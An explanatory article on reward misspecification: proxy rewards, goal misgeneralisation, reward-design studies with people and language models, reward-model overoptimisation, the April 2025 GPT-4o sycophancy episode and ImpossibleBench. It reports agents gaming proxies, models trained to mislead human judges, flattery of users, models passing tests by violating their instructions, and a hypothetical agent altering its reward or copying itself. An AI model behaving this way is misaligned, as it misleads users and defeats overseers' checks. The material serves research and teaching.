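The theorem about all policies is also less alarming than it looks, because a single reversal, however small or unlikely, is enough to make a proxy hackable. Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent learning to wash dishes won't stumble on a policy that scores badly at dishes but solves climate change, and they write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem does mean that a proxy can't be certified as safe for every possible policy if it differs at all from the true reward. Skalse and colleagues recommend checking the trained policy before anyone uses it.

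A correct reward can lead to the same kind of reversal if the agent trains in an inaccurate simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that this is essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies, and that the finite theorem has no equivalent for simulators. It also derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan, within which a relaxed version of the problem cannot occur.

### What happened as agents became more capable

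In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how often training leads to these reversals in four simulated environments: road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxies with deliberate mistakes of three kinds. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Some replaced one consideration with another, such as using average speed instead of commuting time. One measured the right thing in too small an area, by monitoring speed only near a junction.

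The researchers trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true objective. They made the agents more capable mainly by enlarging their neural networks. As the agents became more capable, the true return fell for five of the nine proxies, usually while the proxy return rose. For four of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain network size.

In one clear example, an agent controls cars that are trying to merge onto a motorway. The designer wants short commutes but rewards average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, because stopping can raise the average speed. Suppose there are ten cars and the agent controls one. If it merges, all ten travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops, its car never arrives, but the other nine travel at 25 and the average rises to 22.5.

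The proxy and the true objective were positively correlated in most of the cases, even in runs by trained agents, so checking the correlation would have given a designer little cause for concern. Watching the trend would not have helped much either, because there was little warning before the abrupt drops. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and each detector they reported in detail scored below 60% on at least one task.

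The researchers wrote the mistakes themselves, so we can't use the five-out-of-nine figure to estimate how often ordinary designers' proxies fail. Some of the failures also depend on what counts as the true objective. In the diabetes simulation, agents with larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk, which the proxy rewarded. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they took the view of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, and the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks generally improved the game score too.

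Further reinforcement learning also made language models take more shortcuts in the 2026 experiments that included the sales assistant.

### Catastrophe from a fixed objective

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider agents far more capable than any of these. Their theorem rests on four main assumptions:

- The designer fixes the reward in advance, and it depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brings it about.
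- The agent knows its environment and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.
- Knowing how good one outcome is says nothing about any other, and knowing which outcomes are achievable doesn't help to show which are good.
- An agent that maximises an arbitrary reward does much worse than an untrained agent.

They illustrate the last assumption with a humanoid robot. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little damage. A superintelligent robot that maximised some random function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce images that score highly.

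*Catastrophe* here means a result below some threshold between those two levels. To stay above it, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

bits needed ≥ D / p

D grows as the results of maximising an arbitrary reward get closer to worthless. The other number, p, is the best average chance a capable agent has of achieving any particular outcome. Dividing by p accounts for the fact that if a designer names only one safe outcome, the agent may not be able to achieve it. The reward therefore has to identify roughly 1/p safe outcomes.

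Suppose the threshold is 0.5, maximising an arbitrary reward scores about 0.01, and p is one in a million. D is then about 2.3 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to require far more. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

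However, the terabytes are what it takes to describe an outcome in full, while D depends on how much information it takes to pick out a safe one. If one outcome in a thousand were safe, about ten bits would be enough. The terabyte figure therefore applies only if safe outcomes are extremely rare, which the theorem assumes but doesn't prove. We can also infer a lot about similar outcomes from people's judgements about one. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of equally good outcomes and argue that the amount of information required could still be huge, but they leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

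They also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. If some of the available starting policies are really better than others, then however little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some limit on optimisation will make the agent do better than an untrained one. The law doesn't specify that limit. In practice, developers limit optimisation by keeping the agent close to a starting policy or stopping training early. The law also doesn't cover designers who keep correcting the reward while the agent works, an approach Marklund and colleagues consider promising.

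### A right reward, wrongly learned

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson when the measure is correct. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues described an agent that had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right end. When they placed the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin.

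In every training level, running to the end and going for the coin had earned the same reward, so the reward favoured neither. Researchers call this failure *goal misgeneralisation*. The designer can recognise it by calculating the original reward where the behaviour goes wrong.

| | Boat race | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| What earns reward | Hitting targets | Reaching the coin |
| What the agent does | Circles in a lagoon | Runs to the end of the level |
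| Return when the behaviour goes wrong | High | Low |
| Remedy | Change the reward | Move the coin in some training levels |

Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of specifying a task, so by their definition CoinRun is also a specification failure. The two failures still need different remedies, because a better reward for reaching the coin would not have helped in CoinRun, and more varied race courses would not have made the boat's score a measure of racing.

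CoinRun also supports Alex Turner's broader 2022 argument that reward shapes an agent without necessarily becoming its goal. In the policy-gradient algorithm, the reward only determines which actions become more likely. The finished policy can run without reward. It retains the tendencies that earned reward during training, which may include a tendency to run right.

*Reward Function Design* applies the argument to agents that plan with learned value estimates. Training brings these estimates close to the reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ in new ones, and the agent acts on the estimates. The essay compares this to a person who refuses an addictive drug because they judge in advance that taking it would be bad, even though it would be rewarding. If an agent makes a bad plan, the reward can correct its estimates only after the agent has carried it out. That may be too late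 if the plan was to alter its own reward or copy itself to another computer.

The argument shows that an agent need not adopt reward as its goal, but it doesn't rule this out. An agent that trains in enough different situations might learn to pursue whatever produces reward, even when the designer rewarded it by mistake. *Reward Function Design* describes the resulting dilemma. The more closely an agent's estimates fit the reward, the better it can exploit errors in the reward, but if training stops sooner, the agent may keep aims that nobody chose.

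Punishing an agent for lying can fail in two ways. If the overseers catch every lie during training, an agent that never lies earns the same reward as one that lies only when it expects not to be caught, and the two behave differently only later, when nobody is checking. If the overseers miss some lies that raise the agent's score, an agent that tells those lies earns more than an honest one, so the reward itself is wrong.

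The distinction also affects how far the catastrophe theorem applies. Marklund and colleagues assume an agent that maximises its proxy, but developers usually train a system for a limited time and then use it with its parameters fixed. They acknowledge that such a system isn't explicitly maximising anything during use, and leave open when it would behave as if it were.

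## How well do people and language models write reward functions?

Most designers arrive at a reward by trial and error. They write one, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does and adjust the numbers. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced users of reinforcement learning, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward this way. The researchers then tested how well such people write rewards, on a task small enough for a computer to work out the best policy for any reward they wrote.

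The task, Hungry Thirsty, is a version of the companion experiment in which Singh and colleagues found that the best reward penalised thirst. An agent lives for 200 steps on a small grid, with food in one corner, water in another and walls between some of the squares. It is hungry on every step except when it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks. The designer wants the agent to be hungry on as few steps as possible.

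Thirty people took part. All had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research, and more than half were PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward made up of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The reward had to work wherever the food and water were.

Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout, the policy with the highest return under that reward did not keep the agent fed as much as possible. Booth and colleagues calculated these policies directly, so poor learning can't explain the failures. The participants could have avoided the problem with a reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Every available algorithm could learn from that reward, but 97% of participants added shaping.

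### Drinking for ever

One participant, P25, reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and being only hungry was better than being only thirsty. P25 therefore set the reward to −1 for being both, −0.35 for being only thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink until the run ends, never eating, even though each number looks sensible on its own.

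We can see why by adding up the rewards for one trip to the food and back. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids. For simplicity, we ignore discounting and assume that an agent drinking at the water is never thirsty. We also assume that the agent never gets thirsty on the way to the food, which favours the trip. Once the agent starts eating, it gets thirsty on the tenth meal on average.

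| Stage | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Eat until thirst strikes | 10 | 9 × 1 − 0.35 = 8.65 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | 9 × (−1) = −9 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 |
| Whole trip | 29 | 2.65 |
| Drinking for 29 steps instead | 29 | 29 × 0.3 = 8.7 |

Lowering the 0.3 to 0 would not fix this. Drinking would then earn nothing, but the trip would earn 8.65 − 9 = −0.35, because the thirsty walk back loses more reward than the meals add. Another participant noticed this effect and realised that the penalty for being both hungry and thirsty was too large. Under the plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger, the trip earns 10 and drinking earns 0.

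Whether a reward works can also depend on the layout. Participant P23 submitted −0.05, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, in the same order. With the food three steps away, a round trip takes 17 steps and earns 11.35, while drinking for as long earns 8.5. With the food nine steps away, the trip earns 14.05, while drinking for as long earns 14.5. Booth and colleagues found the same reversal when they computed the best policies. P23 had said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the agent at the water, but the submitted reward gave 0.5 for that state.

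The researchers blame a habit of scoring each state by how good it is to be in. They recorded what participants said as they worked. 83% described ranking states this way, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up or that some states occur more often than others. Earlier research had found the same habit in non-experts who trained agents by giving feedback.

### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

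A designer who keeps adjusting a reward until one algorithm does well may end up with a reward that suits only that algorithm. Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting*, by analogy with a program that memorises its training examples. They looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct at least in the easier layouts. They then trained three standard algorithms on every reward these participants had tried. For 15 of the 22 (68%), at least one algorithm did clearly better with a discarded reward than with the submitted one. In the researchers' example, the agent averaged about 28 steps without hunger per run with a discarded reward and 0.2 with the submitted one.

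This is a demanding test, because the participants were asked only to train the best agent they could with an algorithm they chose, not to write a reward that would also suit other algorithms. The result matters more for research, because a team that tunes a reward using its own algorithm and then compares other algorithms on that reward gives its own an unfair advantage.

The researchers also ranked rewards by how well agents trained on them did at the task, and checked whether the ranking changed with the training settings. They measured agreement with *Kendall's tau*, which, ignoring ties, is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Across 5,196 rewards, the rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a tau of 0.07, which means they agreed on about 53.5% of pairs.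 Changing the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the agent's estimates, gave a tau of 0.11. The researchers also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that participants had written. Tau was 0.25 for one pair of similar algorithms and between −0.08 and 0.13 for the other pairs.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since each score was an average over only ten agents. A new discount factor also changes which policy is best, so we should expect the ranking to change a little. But noise doesn't explain the largest differences. The researchers took a reward function that gives 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 in every other state, and trained 1,000 more agents on it at each discount factor. Agents trained with a discount factor of 0.8 still spent several times as many steps fed as agents trained with 0.99.

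### Rewards written by people without AI expertise

Experts often write faulty rewards, so a simpler way of stating a task might help everyone else. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) compared goals with rewards in a study of 15 people without AI expertise. The participants watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car delivering a passenger, then tried to specify each behaviour both as a goal and as a reward. A goal was a list of facts that had to be true at the end. A reward was a table of points for taking a given action while a given fact was true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase.

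47% of the rewards were correct but only 18% of the goals, although the researchers had expected goals to be easier to get right. The usual mistake in a goal was to include something that had been true only along the way. For example, people listed the robot holding the suitcase, although it had put the suitcase down by the end. When the researchers tested five people with videos changed to show which facts had stopped being true, 73% of goals and 67% of rewards were correct. In another version, which attached points to facts alone, 67% of each were correct.

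Participants still preferred goals. In the first study, 87% found them easier, and writing a goal took 82 seconds on average, compared with 149 for a reward. A separate group of 15 people predicted behaviour about equally well from goals and rewards, with more than 90% of predictions correct.

These results don't show that beginners write rewards as well as experts. The tasks involved no chance, and the agents could not get stuck in loops, so nobody could make the mistake that kept P25's agent at the water. The samples were also small, and Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

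### Checking the rewards of self-driving cars

Published rewards for self-driving cars have similar faults. In a review, Knox and colleagues found reward shaping in 13 of 19 papers. They propose eight checks that a designer can make before choosing a learning algorithm.

| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Payments for a way of driving instead of an outcome, without a guarantee such as potential-based shaping provides |
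| Order of preference | A higher return for a drive that everyone agrees is worse |
| Risk | A chance of crashing that people would not accept |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that trained agents repeat because it pays |
| Missing considerations | Nothing in the reward about, say, passengers' comfort |
| Double counting | Separate penalties for collisions and for repair costs, which overlap |
| Trial and error | Adjustments made to help an agent learn, not to describe the task better |
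| Incomplete description | No mention of the discount factor, or of when a run ends |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault. Failing one of the last four is only a warning.

The shaping in these papers included rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and for overtaking, and penalties for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Knox and colleagues closely examined eight of the papers that used shaping, and none separated the shaping reward from the true reward.

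The preference check compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Presumably everybody prefers the parked car. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, show how easily a reward can favor the crash instead. If each stretch of road earns 1 and a crash subtracts 1, a car that crashes after four stretches has a return of 4 − 1 = 3, while the parked car has 0. Of the nine published rewards with enough detail for this comparison, seven gave the crash the higher return.

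The two rewards that passed could still be far too tolerant of crashes. The next check applies the continuity axiom, by finding the mixture of arriving safely and crashing that is exactly as good as staying parked. If p is the probability of arriving at this *indifference point*, and G is the return of a drive, then

G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

In Knox's slides, arriving returns 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. Solving 0 = 10p − 50(1 − p) gives p = 5/6, so the reward favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. Knox and colleagues convert this probability into a distance:

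kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the trip

The fraction is the number of safe trips per crash, here five, and the 0.5 is the half-trip before the crash. If trips are 10 kilometres long, a car that crashes every 55 kilometres is as good as one that stays parked.

Knox and colleagues compared the nine rewards with estimated crash rates for human drivers, including drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. Even the most cautious reward would have favoured driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers, so none of the nine required driving as safe as theirs. One of the nine came from a racing game and shouldn't be held to a real-world standard. The estimate for drunk teenagers is crude, since it is the age group's crash rate multiplied by 37, but it would have to be too low by a factor of 2,000 to change the result for the most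 cautious reward.

In the example from the slides, a sensible standard such as a million kilometres per crash would require raising the penalty from 50 to about a million. An algorithm that clips rewards would undo this change by cutting the penalty to 1.

One objection is that such penalties can prevent learning. A beginner crashes often, so under a heavy penalty the agent may correctly learn that staying still earns more reward than driving, and never move again. Knox and colleagues reply that this is a training problem, which a designer can solve without changing the task description. The designer could start the agent from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a light crash penalty as an openly temporary form of shaping. The penalty would then have to rise to its true value as the agent improves, because one chosen to suit a beginner would be too weak for a better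 driver.

All nine rewards date from 2017 to 2020, so they are weak evidence of how companies train cars today. But they do show what trial and error can miss, because all eight teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their reward until the trained car drove acceptably.

### A score to calculate before training

A designer can extend the preference check from two drives to many. An expert looks at pairs of runs and says which is better in each, and the designer then calculates which run in each pair has the higher return. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* summarises how well the two sets of answers agree:

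coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the expert and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X counts the pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y counts those that tie only in the expert's opinion. The result is a form of Kendall's tau that ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Without ties, it is (P − Q)/(P + Q).

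With the reward of 1 per stretch of road and −1 for a crash, a journey of eight stretches returns 8 for arriving, 3 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked. An expert would rank arriving first, parking second and crashing last. The reward's ranking matches the expert's on two of the three pairs but puts crashing above parking, so the coefficient is 1/3. If the expert had compared only arriving with each of the other two, the coefficient would have been 1. A high coefficient is therefore reassuring only if the pairs include the failures that matter.

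The coefficient is quick to compute because it doesn't require training an agent. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether it helps designers in practice. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, trying to match an expert's preferences between pairs of video clips. After every adjustment, all of them saw the returns of both runs in each pair, and six also saw the coefficient.

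The researchers then trained agents on the final rewards. When the rewards came from people who had seen the coefficient, agents touched down on the landing pad in 63% of runs on average, compared with 20% for the other group. The people who had seen the coefficient also found the work less demanding. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, because there were so few participants and both averages have standard errors of about 20 percentage points. Still, the apparent benefit of a single summary number is striking, because these people could already see whether each pair agreed.

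Participants still adjusted the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient, compared with 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed a smooth version of the coefficient that a program can maximise automatically. The designer then doesn't have to adjust the weights by hand, but an expert still has to make the comparisons.

### Language models that write reward code

Language models can now do the adjusting as well. The best-known system is Eureka, from 2023, and many later ones follow the same loop, which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) sets out:

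1. A language model reads a description of the task, often with the simulator's code, and writes several reward functions as short programs.
2. The system checks that the programs run.
3. A learning algorithm trains an agent on each reward.
4. The system judges the agents, for example by their success rate or by showing videos of them to a model that can interpret images.
5. It keeps the best reward and gives the language model feedback on it, and the model writes a new batch.

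In one run of Eureka, a language model wrote eight rewards for making a robot arm press a button, and one agent was trained with each for a million steps. The best agent succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did. Eureka then gave the language model a report of how each component of the best reward, such as the one for reaching the button, had changed during training, and the model used it to revise the weights and terms.

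Rewards written this way can be better than those written by people. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, tested Eureka on 12 tasks in which a robot arm handles objects on a table. Agents trained on Eureka's rewards succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 74% for agents trained on the detailed rewards that came with the tasks.

But a language model can make the same mistakes as a human designer. In Wang and colleagues' key-and-door grid, one model wrote a reward function that gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. Fifty such steps add up to a reward of 1, so the agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of runs.

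Much of the benefit of revision in their experiments may come from giving the model a fixed list of common mistakes. On that grid, rewards written in one attempt led to success in 58.3% of runs, and revised ones in 97.6%. When the researchers gave the model only the training results and asked for a better reward, the success rate was 68.6%. Adding the list, with no diagnosis of the reward at hand, raised it to 87.6%. When they put the same warnings into the first request, they found no conclusive benefit from revising in any of six comparisons across three language models and two tasks.

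*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) reports a broader comparison, a benchmark called BIRD. It covers six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks, with the same language model writing every reward. All but one method trained 40 agents per search. REvolve, which keeps a varied population of rewards instead of only the best one, performed best overall but fell behind on humanoid robots. The other five methods were hard to tell apart by performance.

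The researchers also switched on 30 design choices one at a time, some from earlier papers and some of their own. Only four clearly helped:

- judging each agent at the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking rewards by whether their agents completed the task
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its conversation.

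Many of the more elaborate ideas made little difference. Later rounds of revision also helped less and less, probably because the language model mostly changed the reward's weights and seldom its structure.

### Success without the intended behaviour

Step 4 of the loop requires a performance measure, and the search will select rewards that score well on it. In one of Lee and colleagues' tasks, a humanoid robot had to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep in contact with it and push it to a target. Eureka selected rewards by numerical results alone, and its robot threw the package to the target.

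Lee and colleagues added a model that takes videos of each agent as input and scores every part of the instruction separately. In one round, its output described the robot leaning on the box with its upper body instead of using both hands. The system then multiplied the reward for moving the box by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If either hand is off the box, that score is 0, so the robot gets no reward for moving the box.

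Across four humanoid tasks, this raised the average instruction-following score from 0.47 with Eureka to 0.70, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the success rate fell slightly. The benchmark's hand-written rewards scored 0.25. A language model also assigned these scores, so any mistake it shared with the model guiding the search would not show up in them.

In the BIRD study, two raters watched 257 clips of trained agents without knowing which method had produced them, and judged whether each agent had completed its task and whether it had done so naturally. Of 67 humanoid policies for walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the *reference reward*, the one that comes with the benchmark. The raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed at high speed instead of walking or crawling as a person would.

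The reference reward, which people had written, was at least partly at fault. The researchers hand-wrote two simple programs, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies. Searching for better training rewards could not have fixed this, because most of the methods used the reference reward to decide which candidates to keep.

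In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a simulated patient's itch. One policy earned over 75% of the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. Someone watching the video could easily miss this because force isn't visible.

The study had only two raters, both of whom co-wrote the paper, and they agreed less about naturalness than about completion. Their verdict on the humanoids is still hard to dispute, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for those clips were the lowest possible. The study gives less reason to trust a model as the judge. For the agents with the highest benchmark scores, the model's ratings were further from those scores than the human ratings were. But where the benchmark rewards hopping backwards, a judge that disagrees with it may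 be right.

### Describing a task or comparing outcomes

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) tested whether language models would write better rewards if people described their aims more fully. It used three of the simulations in which Pan and colleagues had studied faulty proxies: pandemic policy, insulin treatment and motorway traffic. For each simulation, the researchers took two existing rewards as the true objective. One language model read the code of the true reward and described it in great detail, and another wrote a reward from that description. The researchers then calculated the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient between the written reward and the true one over 500 runs.

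They compared this with a method of their own, called EARS, which works from preferences:

1. Two language models, one playing the person with the aims and the other a facilitator, agree on a few quantities that matter, such as the number of critical cases and the strictness of a lockdown. They also guess the range of each quantity's total over a whole run.
2. The system makes up trajectories by picking random totals within these ranges.
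3. A person, a formula or a language model says which of two imagined trajectories is better. The system picks pairs whose order is still uncertain.
4. It finds weights for the quantities that fit the answers.

A few answers can narrow the weights considerably. Suppose somebody prefers 100 critical cases and 60 days of strict lockdown to 200 cases and 20 days. They accept 40 more days to avoid 100 cases, so one case counts for more than 0.4 days of lockdown. If they also prefer 200 cases and 20 days to 100 cases and 180 days, one case counts for less than 1.6 days.

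In the table, both methods use the detailed description. For EARS, a language model read it and then compared the imagined trajectories.

| True objective | Reward written directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin: lowest health risk | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: lowest cost and risk of death | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Pandemic: strict and steady lockdown | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Traffic: speed and safe distances | 0.17 | 0.20 |
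| Traffic: speed only | 1.00 | 0.97 |

In the remaining pandemic case, which balanced infections against strictness, neither method scored above 0.32. A detailed description was enough when the aim was only to maximise traffic speed, but often not when the reward had to balance several concerns. Results were mostly similar with a shorter description, like one a careful person might write, though EARS did worse than direct writing on traffic speed and safe distances.

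EARS may do better partly because an imagined trajectory already consists of totals, so anyone comparing two of them is judging whole runs. P25 had to assign a number to each state and predict how the numbers would add up.

The preferences in these comparisons came from a language model or from a formula based on the true reward, not from people, and many imagined trajectories would be physically impossible, so we don't know how well a doctor or a health official could judge them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also didn't train agents on the finished rewards, because training in these simulations takes a lot of computation. A high coefficient shows only that a reward ranks a sample of runs correctly, and most of Pan and colleagues' faulty proxies were also positively correlated with the true objective.

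## What can stand for a good answer when training a language model?

Nobody has a formula that scores every answer to every question, so developers train on substitutes. They fit a reward model to people's choices between answers, run an automatic check such as a software test, or have a second model score each answer against a written rubric. The model being trained usually receives a single number once the answer is finished.

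### Rewards from people's choices

People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to score each one. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used about 900 such choices to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, without writing a reward function for it. OpenAI applied the method to language models, and in 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

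The choices train a *reward model*, which predicts how people would judge an answer and supplies the reward. Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, then

P(a person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose somebody asks how to get red wine out of a shirt, and the reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1. The formula predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. The loss for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the formula gave it, so each choice of A adds 0.31 to the loss and each choice of B adds 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average loss over many thousands of pairs. If more than 27% of people pick B, the two scores move closer together.

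The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction. Adding a constant to every score is harmless here, as it was in chess.

A single score per answer hides disagreement between people. If 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% a long one, the short answer scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A model that maximises this reward will give everyone the short answer, including the 40% who wanted the long one. The difference in scores would be the same if everyone were nearly indifferent and picked the short answer six times in ten.

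The reward also leaves out whatever people can't see when they choose between answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on rewards meant to predict human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. Training did not make the models better at difficult reading questions or programming problems, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

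### When more training makes answers worse

A reward model is only reliable for answers similar to the ones people compared, and training moves a language model's answers away from these. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured the effect in 2022. Asking people to judge answers throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked its answers with the large one.

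The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R = d × (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the one it started from. A larger α means faster gains at first, and a larger β means that they run out sooner. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the curve gives:

| KL divergence | d | Gold score |
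|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 64 | 8 | −0.32 |

In this example, the answers are best at a divergence of 7.4, and by 64 they are worse than before training. Larger reward models had a lower β in the experiment. Lowering β to 0.4 here moves the peak to a divergence of about 20 and raises its height to 1.79. The researchers found a similar rise and fall when they left the language model unchanged, had it write many answers and kept the one with the highest score.

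A developer who sees only the small model's score can't tell when the peak has passed, so they need new human judgements during training to find it. The experiment also can't show exactly where the peak would be with human judges, because its gold standard was a model.

Some later methods train the language model directly on a limited set of comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

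It is harder to predict how much extra data would help. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the 2022 experiments varied the number of comparisons but yielded no explicit law for its effect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

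OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company defending the idea because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI concluded that the addition had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

This can happen without any change to the main reward. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on expected thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs-up counts half as much as the main reward, the honest answer has the higher total, 1.10 to 1.05. If it counts 0.6 times as much, the flattering answer does, 1.14 to 1.12.

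The checks before release had the same weakness. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article on the episode, reports that testers had been told to look at tone and style but had no explicit instructions about flattery. Some felt that the model was slightly "off", but users in a trial had reacted well to it, and OpenAI released it. When a reward already favors answers that users like, a trial that measures the same thing is a poor check on it.

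Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, and it did not publish an experiment that isolated the thumbs data. OpenAI also pointed out in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that no single default personality can suit 500 million weekly users. This would still be a problem even with a perfect record of what the average user prefers.

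### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known one, and in software, it can run the code against a set of tests. Checking an answer usually takes far less work than finding it, so a developer can reward millions of attempts. Such a check is also more dependable than a reward model, which can misjudge answers unlike those it was trained on. If the correct answer to a problem is 17, the check works even when the language model reaches 17 by a new method. Training can therefore continue for much longer before the reward stops being informative.

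In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its R1-Zero model with rewards for correct answers and for a required format. It chose not to use a trained reward model, partly because it expected the language model to exploit one. Training raised the share of problems the model solved on a single attempt at AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%. The rewards did not depend on whether people could follow the reasoning, and R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the next version, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced accuracy.

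Software tests leave out some of what a project's maintainers care about. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the passing solutions that METR reviewed was good enough to use without changes. Common faults included missing documentation and poor test coverage, which the projects' tests didn't check.

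### Passing the tests without doing the task

The model in METR's study tried to write the requested code, but models can also pass tests without solving the task. To measure how often this happens, Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini built *ImpossibleBench* (2025) from existing programming benchmarks. They altered the tests to contradict the written task, so a model can pass only by violating its instructions. GPT-5 passed on 76% of the tasks in one version, and more capable models generally passed more often.

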